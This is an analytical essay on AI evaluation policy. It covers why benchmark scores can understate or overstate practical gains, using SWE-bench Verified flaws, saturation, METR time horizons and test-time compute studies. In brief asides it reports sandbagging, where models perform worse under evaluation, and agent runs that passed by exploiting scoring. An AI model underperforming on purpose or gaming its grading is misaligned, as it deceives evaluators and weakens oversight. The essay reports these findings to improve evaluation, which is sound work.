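# AI Evaluation and Transparency Policy When Practical Gains Outrun Benchmark Scores

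## How benchmark scores are made and how they reach policymakers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, a typical benchmark, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores with those of older models and competitors. The scores may also appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The system card of a coding model might list its programming scores along with the results of tests for help with cyberattacks.

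Results like these have long influenced AI funding and policy. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech transcription benchmark from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed that the best AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods, which contributed to about 25 years of scarce funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and interest returned. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmarks now also figure in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, they are relevant to the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and to which general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk.

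Sometimes a model brings large practical gains while its benchmark scores barely move. A practical gain is an improvement in what people or organisations can do with a model in real work, whether or not a benchmark records it. If a new model writes both a bug fix and the documentation a software project requires, its users benefit, but on a benchmark that only runs the code, its score doesn't reflect the documentation. What should evaluators, regulators and developers do when a model's best performance, or what its users achieve with it, rises faster than its published score?

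Benchmark scores can also overstate practical gains, and this error is probably better documented. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the mismatch between tests and reality the "evaluation gap", and judge that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Correcting for one error can make the other worse. A regulator who learns to discount flat scores is more easily misled by a developer with a mediocre model and good anecdotes.

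### The path of one score

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. It is a useful example because most major developers have reported scores on it, and because OpenAI, which assembled it, later publicly criticized its flaws.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 drew on resolved problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems with it. Each report was paired with the change a human had made to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how expert engineers then reviewed 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to a problem, removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests, and kept 500. This made the grading fairer but also removed much of what makes programming hard, since working out what a vague request means is a large part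 of the job. The score therefore doesn't cover other programming languages, unclear requests or problems that nobody has yet solved.

Next, the evaluator runs the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. One example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets a model open files and run commands. The evaluator also sets the test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, measured in tokens (word fragments), money or time. A limit of 100,000 tokens per problem allows more trial and error than a limit of 10,000. Elicitation is all the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, attempts and test-time compute, so a test that allows one attempt and no tools involves little of it.

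A percentage reported alone does not show these choices or any technical faults in the test run, though both can affect the score. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that changing the scaffold alone shifts results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The best published score rose by six percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the half year before OpenAI's audit, so a change of scaffold can make more difference than six months of measured progress. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI itself can run 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. On a similar test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, engineers at Anthropic saw as many as 6% of tasks fail through infrastructure errors, most of which were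 unrelated to the model's ability.

Grading is automatic. Each problem has one group of tests that fail on the faulty code and should pass once it is fixed, and another group that should pass both before and after the fix. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass, so a nearly complete fix scores the same as no answer.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

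Unlike those flaws, which lower scores, contamination raises them. It occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes from later in the project's history. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or problem texts from memory for at least some tasks.

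The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 83.6%, or less if the 362 problems outside the audit also contain flaws. The best published score was 80.9%. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from a ceiling in the test, and a model that scored above it might have done so by recalling memorized solutions.

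The evaluator then averages 500 passes and failures into one percentage, which does not show which problems the model solved, how long it took, what it cost or how much chance affected the result. If the 500 results were independent draws, a score of 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and two models would have to differ by about five points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem could detect smaller differences, but a launch table does not allow that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a February 2026 ranking in which all the models ran on the same scaffold and the top four scored between 75.6% and 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points below its predecessor there, but it ranked first on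 the Arena, where people vote blind between two models' answers.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that it can no longer distinguish between them. MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, is a clearer case. In early 2026, the leading 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2%.

In the list of takeaways at the front of its report, Stanford HAI wrote that performance on SWE-bench Verified had gone from 60% to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline" in a year. It had rescaled each benchmark so that the human reference score counts as 100%, but its web page for the report left out the words about the human baseline. The news site The Decoder repeated the shorter wording in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, reporting a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Anyone who read only that would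 conclude that AI could now fix almost every fault in the set, when the best raw scores were around 77% to 81%. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described progress on the same benchmark as slowing, so a reader could have seen conflicting accounts of AI coding progress within one spring.

Bengio and colleagues state that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations for highly consequential choices about releasing models. OpenAI includes tracking and forecasting coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Policies of this kind often contain a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards or other action. A company might promise, for example, to tighten security once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Whoever applies the threshold uses a score to reach a yes-or-no decision,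 and may never learn what scaffold, budget or ceiling affected that score.

### Average, best case and everyday use

People use the same score to mean three different things and seldom say which. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, argues more generally that evaluators who publish a score commit themselves to some view of what a higher score means, even if they don't state it.

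A benchmark score is a model's average performance under test conditions. Some newer measures refine this. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is one number fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. It allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which develops such an index, acknowledges that the index leaves out speed and price and inherits test setups that often differ from those of real products. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems in late 2025 had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success and about 25 minutes, roughly a fifth as long, at 80%.

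Average scores are the wrong measure for danger and for some kinds of discovery. If a model succeeds at a hard task in 10% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts and can recognise a success has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of getting at least one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are necessary only for measuring averages, and that finding the limits of what is possible requires measuring best-case performance with ample resources. The paper proposes open-world evaluations, which test an AI on one or a few long, real tasks and judge it by a close reading of what it did. For example, an agent might be asked to build a phone app and get it into an app store. If a login puzzle meant to keep out bots stops the agent, a human may step in, because the puzzle has nothing to do with the ability being tested. One success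 shows that a task is possible, but not how often the AI would succeed.

What people achieve with a deployed model also depends on how they use it. Uplift studies measure this directly by comparing how people perform with and without AI help. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower on complex tasks, though they believed it was speeding them up. They also cite evidence that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together. A flat benchmark score can accompany new harms as well as new benefits. In another study they describe, language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

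### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and its second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its main criticism of benchmarks is that they overstate how well AI systems perform in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite outdated tests, contamination and narrow tasks, as well as an agent whose working code still needed substantial human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

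Several other findings in the same volume suggest that scores can understate what AI can do. Results depend so heavily on prompts and examples that it is hard to prove a model cannot do something. More test-time compute can raise a model's abilities after its developer has finished training it. In experiments, models have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Leading companies also have internal models, which they have trained and may already use in their own work but have not released. A company's engineers might write code with one for months before any customer can. On this evidence, scores can be too high or too low, so a fixed adjustment to every score would not correct them.

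Stanford HAI concluded that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to stay hard, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. The institute also reported that developers disclose less about their strongest models and that outside testers sometimes get lower scores than the developers did, yet in its own charts it assumes that company figures are accurate. It gives invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% for nine widely used benchmarks, but the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be invalid. If it means that here, the rate over a whole benchmark could be far lower than 42%.

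All this contributes to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma for officials. Rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Flat scores make waiting look safer than it is, because a better model may have no room left to score higher on the test. Developers are better placed to notice the improvement because they have internal evaluation results and often a stronger model than the public can use, while outsiders mostly see what developers choose to publish.

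## Why scores stop rising while models improve

Every benchmark has a highest possible score, and as models approach it, each further improvement adds less to the score. A formula from educational testing describes this. If ability and difficulty are numbers on one scale, the chance that a model solves a problem is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The same improvement in ability adds fewer points when a model's score is already high. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the problems scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. A model three units above the difficulty scores 95.3%, and one more unit raises that to 98.2%, a gain of about three points.

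Those three points can make a large difference to users. Failures fall from about one in 21 attempts to one in 56, which leaves less than half as many to find and repair. But the gain can be hard to distinguish from chance. On a test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, the rise from 50% to 73% is nearly five times the standard error of the difference between two scores. The rise from 95.3% to 98.2% is only about 1.65 times the standard error, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require.

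The calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose a third of them have difficulty 0, a third 3 and a third 6. Raising ability from 6 to 7 then lifts the score from 82% to 90%, because the model was still failing many of the hardest problems. Raising it from 9 to 10 lifts the score only from 98.3% to 99.4%, so a mix of difficulties only delays the point at which scores level off. The formula also assumes a single kind of ability. If a model gets better at something the benchmark doesn't test, its score stays the same, however low it was to begin with.

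### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks chosen from developers' reports and the research literature. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, e^(−R²), equals 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond what chance would explain. They found high or very high saturation, an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

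The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one choice, though the ranking of benchmarks from more to less saturated is more reliable. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth-best 86%, the saturation index is 0.86, which is high, but it would be only 0.05 with all 400 questions in the formula. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

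The index also can't distinguish a saturated test from stalled progress. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation, not saturation, when top scores cluster well below the ceiling. But their formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% get the same index as five tied at 95%. The difference matters to officials because at 40%, AI may have stopped improving at the task, at least for a while.

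Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. The trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age also stood out in a regression that took other properties into account. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test a smaller standard error and so a lower saturation index for the same gap.

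Benchmark designers sometimes keep their questions private so that models cannot memorize the answers. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study was unlikely to detect a protective effect unless it was very large. The advice is still sensible, because a model that improves without memorizing answers will reach the top of a private test too. Benchmarks with expert-curated questions seemed to saturate more slowly than others of a similar age, but using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

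### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty problems lower the highest score a model can reach honestly. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's problems reject correct answers, and the model's chance of success on the rest follows the same formula. A rise from 95.3% to 98.2% would then be measured as a rise from 90.5% to 93.3%. The measured gain is only slightly smaller, but an analyst who didn't know about the faults and worked backwards through the formula would infer a gain of 0.38 units of ability, when the real gain was one unit. The analyst would also think the model had 6.7 points left to gain, although five of those points are out of reach for any honest solution.

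In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI confirmed flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%. One of the flawed problems comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original fix repaired three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`, and the benchmark's tests check all three, but the problem description mentions only one. Models often repaired that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

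The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the half year before the audit. Because of these flaws, that rise is consistent with either a large gain in ability or none. If models never pass a flawed problem, success on the 418 sound ones rose from about 90% to 97%. By the formula above, that gain in ability is about three and a half times as large as the one calculated from the raw scores. But if the later model passed 31 flawed problems from memory, as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, and the earlier model passed none, then success on the sound problems stayed at 89% to 90% and the later model was no better.

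OpenAI tested for memorization by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. GPT-5 was given the problem, the human fix and the tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the strongest cases OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given away the solution. Given only one problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This is good evidence that some of the problems were in the models' training data. It doesn't show how many points memorization added to any model's score, which we would need to know to choose between the two accounts.

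OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

A model can score above the calculated ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Even if it solved all 418 sound problems, it must also have passed about 50 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed. It may have memorized some of the fixes and correctly guessed the unstated details in others. Guessing well about a vague request is useful in programming, so some of the excess could be real skill, but the score alone can't show how much.

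### Small gains that add up over long tasks

A small gain on short problems can mean a large gain on long ones. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step's outcome is independent of the others. A model that gets 98% of steps right completes 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of these projects. At 99%, it completes 37%. The score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by one point, while users would see nearly three times as many finished projects. A high score can also overstate what a model can do, since the model that scores 98% on single steps fails at 87% of the projects.

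Agents often notice a failed step and try again, which weakens the effect. For an agent that never recovers, cutting errors from 2% to 1% of steps nearly triples the completion rate, from 13% to 37%. The same cut raises the rate by about 65%, from 37% to 61%, for an agent that repairs half of its errors, and by about 11%, from 82% to 90%, for one that repairs nine in ten. Learning to recover is itself a large improvement, though. An agent that still makes a mistake on 2% of steps but learns to repair half of them goes from completing 13% of projects to 37%, and a benchmark that stops at the first answer would not measure this gain.

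It is also doubtful that success at each step is independent of success at the others. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If luck at each step decided the outcome, far fewer tasks would be all success or all failure. The model seems instead to either have the abilities a task requires or lack them.

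Evidence from real work suggests that failures compound over longer tasks, but less than they would if steps were independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If steps were independent and the longer tasks had twice as many, success on the longer tasks would be the square of success on the shorter ones, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. Agents did much better than that, but success still grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks (2.7) than on the shorter ones (2). Part of the pattern may come from differences in the kind of work. In the same data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs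 and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Time horizons and their upper limit

Measuring the length of task that a model can complete is an obvious remedy if percentage scores are approaching 100% and long tasks show gains that short ones don't. METR proposed this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

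METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For tasks without a reliable human time, it relies on an estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task several times. METR looks for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring, corrects those, and fits a curve to the results:

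chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. This is the formula for ability and difficulty again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

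A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, so it doesn't show how long an AI can run without supervision. It also applies only to the kind of task tested. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to look at a screen and operate a computer.

Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no fixed maximum. But measuring one requires enough tasks that the best model fails, and METR began to run out of them in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's progress report of February 2026 described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

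METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were hard enough to set an upper limit on its estimated ability. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours is extrapolation.

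Choices in the analysis also changed the estimate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

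METR also found that its human times are noisy. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely overestimates, and correcting for that might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Earlier, METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lower the 50% horizon of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizon. METR's measure was meant to track progress beyond a benchmark's ceiling, but it may have overstated how long a task Opus 4.6 could do half the time and understated how long a task it could do fairly reliably.

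METR could give only a lower bound for the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested in March 2026. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A new model could be twice as good as Mythos Preview at long software tasks without METR being able to show it.

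The AI critic Gary Marcus correctly notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite would still have plenty of room to measure progress at a success rate of 80% or 95%. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses anyway. But very high rates are hard to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

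METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks extend the range of the old measure, but the weaker results on judgment are a reason not to read a long time horizon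 on software tasks as evidence of equal progress elsewhere.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A capability index takes a different route around the ceiling. When one benchmark fills up, harder ones take over, and a statistical model joins them. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that the score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI gathers scores for many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best, all at once.

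The method can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have α equal to 1. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 95.3%, so Y is three units more capable than X. On the harder one, Y scores 50% and model Z scores 73%, so Z is one unit more capable than Y. Z is therefore four units more capable than X, although X and Z have no test in common. Z would have scored 98.2% on the easier benchmark, which is almost the same as Y's 95.3%.

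The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's index are harmless conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixes them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A bigger problem is that the index has equal steps only because the formula makes them equal. Under the S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in capability as raising it from 95.3% to 98.2%. Under a normal distribution, the step near the top would be about 0.7 times as large as the one in the middle. Under a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme results more likely, it would be about 12 times as large.

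Better data could rule out some of these curves, but the choice is often hard to settle. When METR compared curves for its time horizons, several predicted results not used to fit them about equally well. Benchmarks may also follow curves of different shapes. An index that assumes one shape for all of them could show steady progress when capability was speeding up or slowing down.

The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason through problems in many steps, and researchers have published many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. The index has risen faster since about then. This may be because AI improved faster or because the mix of tests shifted toward what the new models do best. Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the ceiling on scores either. If the best model nearly maxes out the hardest test in the collection, the index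 can rank it above its rivals but can't measure precisely how far ahead it is.

The same problem with units is easier to see in time horizons. METR's formula defines ability as the logarithm of the horizon, so a constant rise in ability appears as exponential growth in hours. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take about 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2 could manage two months earlier. If capability is proportional to hours, those two months brought as much progress as all previous AI history. If every doubling counts equally, they brought one of the roughly ten and a half doublings since GPT-3.5. METR's data fit either description. Officials can use time horizons to judge which of two models is better if the gap is large enough, but any claim that progress is slowing or speeding up depends on the unit of capability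 chosen.

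## How test budgets and tools hide ability

Two models can tie on a benchmark because the test stopped both early. One of them might score far higher with ten times as many tokens, or with a scaffold that keeps better notes.

Many developers let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and this setting can matter as much as the choice of model. *GIM* (2026), which presents a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, treats each setting as a separate model and places them on an ability scale like the one used above to explain saturation. Going from the low to the high setting raised Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.92 units, enough to raise a 50% chance of solving a problem to 72%. GPT-5.4 gained 0.62 units. These two were among the models that gained most, and their gains were comparable to the gap between two leading models.

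### The launch of GPT-5.5

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that this makes single scores misleading. His main example in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (June 2026) is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Brown's account, its launch scores were only modestly better than GPT-5.4's, and people were sceptical until they used the model. A comparison at equal token budgets also showed a clearer gap between the two models.

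A launch table could understate a new model's gain if the models used different numbers of tokens. In an invented example, an old model scores 70% using 100,000 tokens per task and a new one scores 73% using 40,000, so the table shows a gain of three points. If the old model would score only 60% when stopped at 40,000 tokens, the gain at equal budgets is 13 points.

Brown's account of the launch numbers matches the results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which scored GPT-5.5 at 60 on its combined index and GPT-5.4 at 57. His account of the reaction is more doubtful, because most of the opinions users posted in the first days were favourable. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had relied almost entirely on Claude for programming, began using GPT-5.5 as well. Some users saw no difference from GPT-5.4, and one said that colleagues were switching back. A common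 complaint was that the model followed instructions too literally. Because users volunteered these opinions, they can't show how typical each view was, but they don't suggest that the public was sceptical at first and later changed its mind.

Brown also works for OpenAI, which benefits from any explanation that makes modest scores look better. He compares models at equal token budgets, which favors GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI had raised the price per token, the model's lead would be smaller at equal cost. OpenAI had already said that the new model needs fewer tokens and that real costs had therefore fallen, but several users found that it used up their allowance faster.

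Brown's proposal doesn't depend on the GPT-5.5 story. He wants evaluators to plot performance against test-time compute or cost, and he wants companies' policies on severe risks to account for realistic high-compute use. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks models on a family of reasoning puzzles, already plots score against cost per task.

### What larger budgets changed

Better evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but doesn't sell any. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added the institute's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. The combined data cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

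The researchers made three changes to the usual way of testing. They gave each run on the five main benchmarks a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens. They used compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of a long run with a summary. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers, ending the run if it gave three equivalent answers in a row. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

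The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the extended budget. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the total gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio, so that the five benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
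| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro. But on Terminal-Bench, the gain was small largely because the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The effect of a tenfold increase is unknown, but these results are hardly evidence of a plateau.

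HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger token budget didn't help. A budget 625 times as large added almost nothing to scores, and all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, most failed runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, with plenty of tokens left. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely.

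Both cybersecurity tests had even higher token limits. On 71 exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step network attack, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million. The scores at those limits are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do.

Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks. The average score rose between the first answer and the best one by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points if the model knew which answers were wrong and 9.3 if it didn't.

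But the scoring is generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The generous score is a fair measure of some dangers, such as hacking, because an attacker can see which attempt works. It overstates medical help, because a patient who asks a chatbot for advice can't tell which of five answers is right.

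Splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of problems solved by at least one run rose from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67% to 70%, and newer models generally gained less from the split. The researchers used compaction in every run, so the study can't isolate its effect.

The most important result for interpreting flat scores is that, on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Across the benchmarks, newer models mainly solved harder problems and solved them more consistently, while their token savings were less regular. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between an old model and a new one. This supports the general form of Brown's argument, but the study stopped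 at GPT-5.4, so it can't confirm his figures for GPT-5.5.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of a scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it wins compared with people. The first scores were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

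The scaffold was partly responsible for the low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, with its reasoning kept and compaction turned on, as in the company's own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

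François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks it is fair to use general settings that are available to any customer, but rules out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He conceded that comparisons are less even when settings differ between companies, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

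That headline's claim is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% appears to come from the restricted set used for the official leaderboard. With the same official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the restricted set, so the public games are probably easier.

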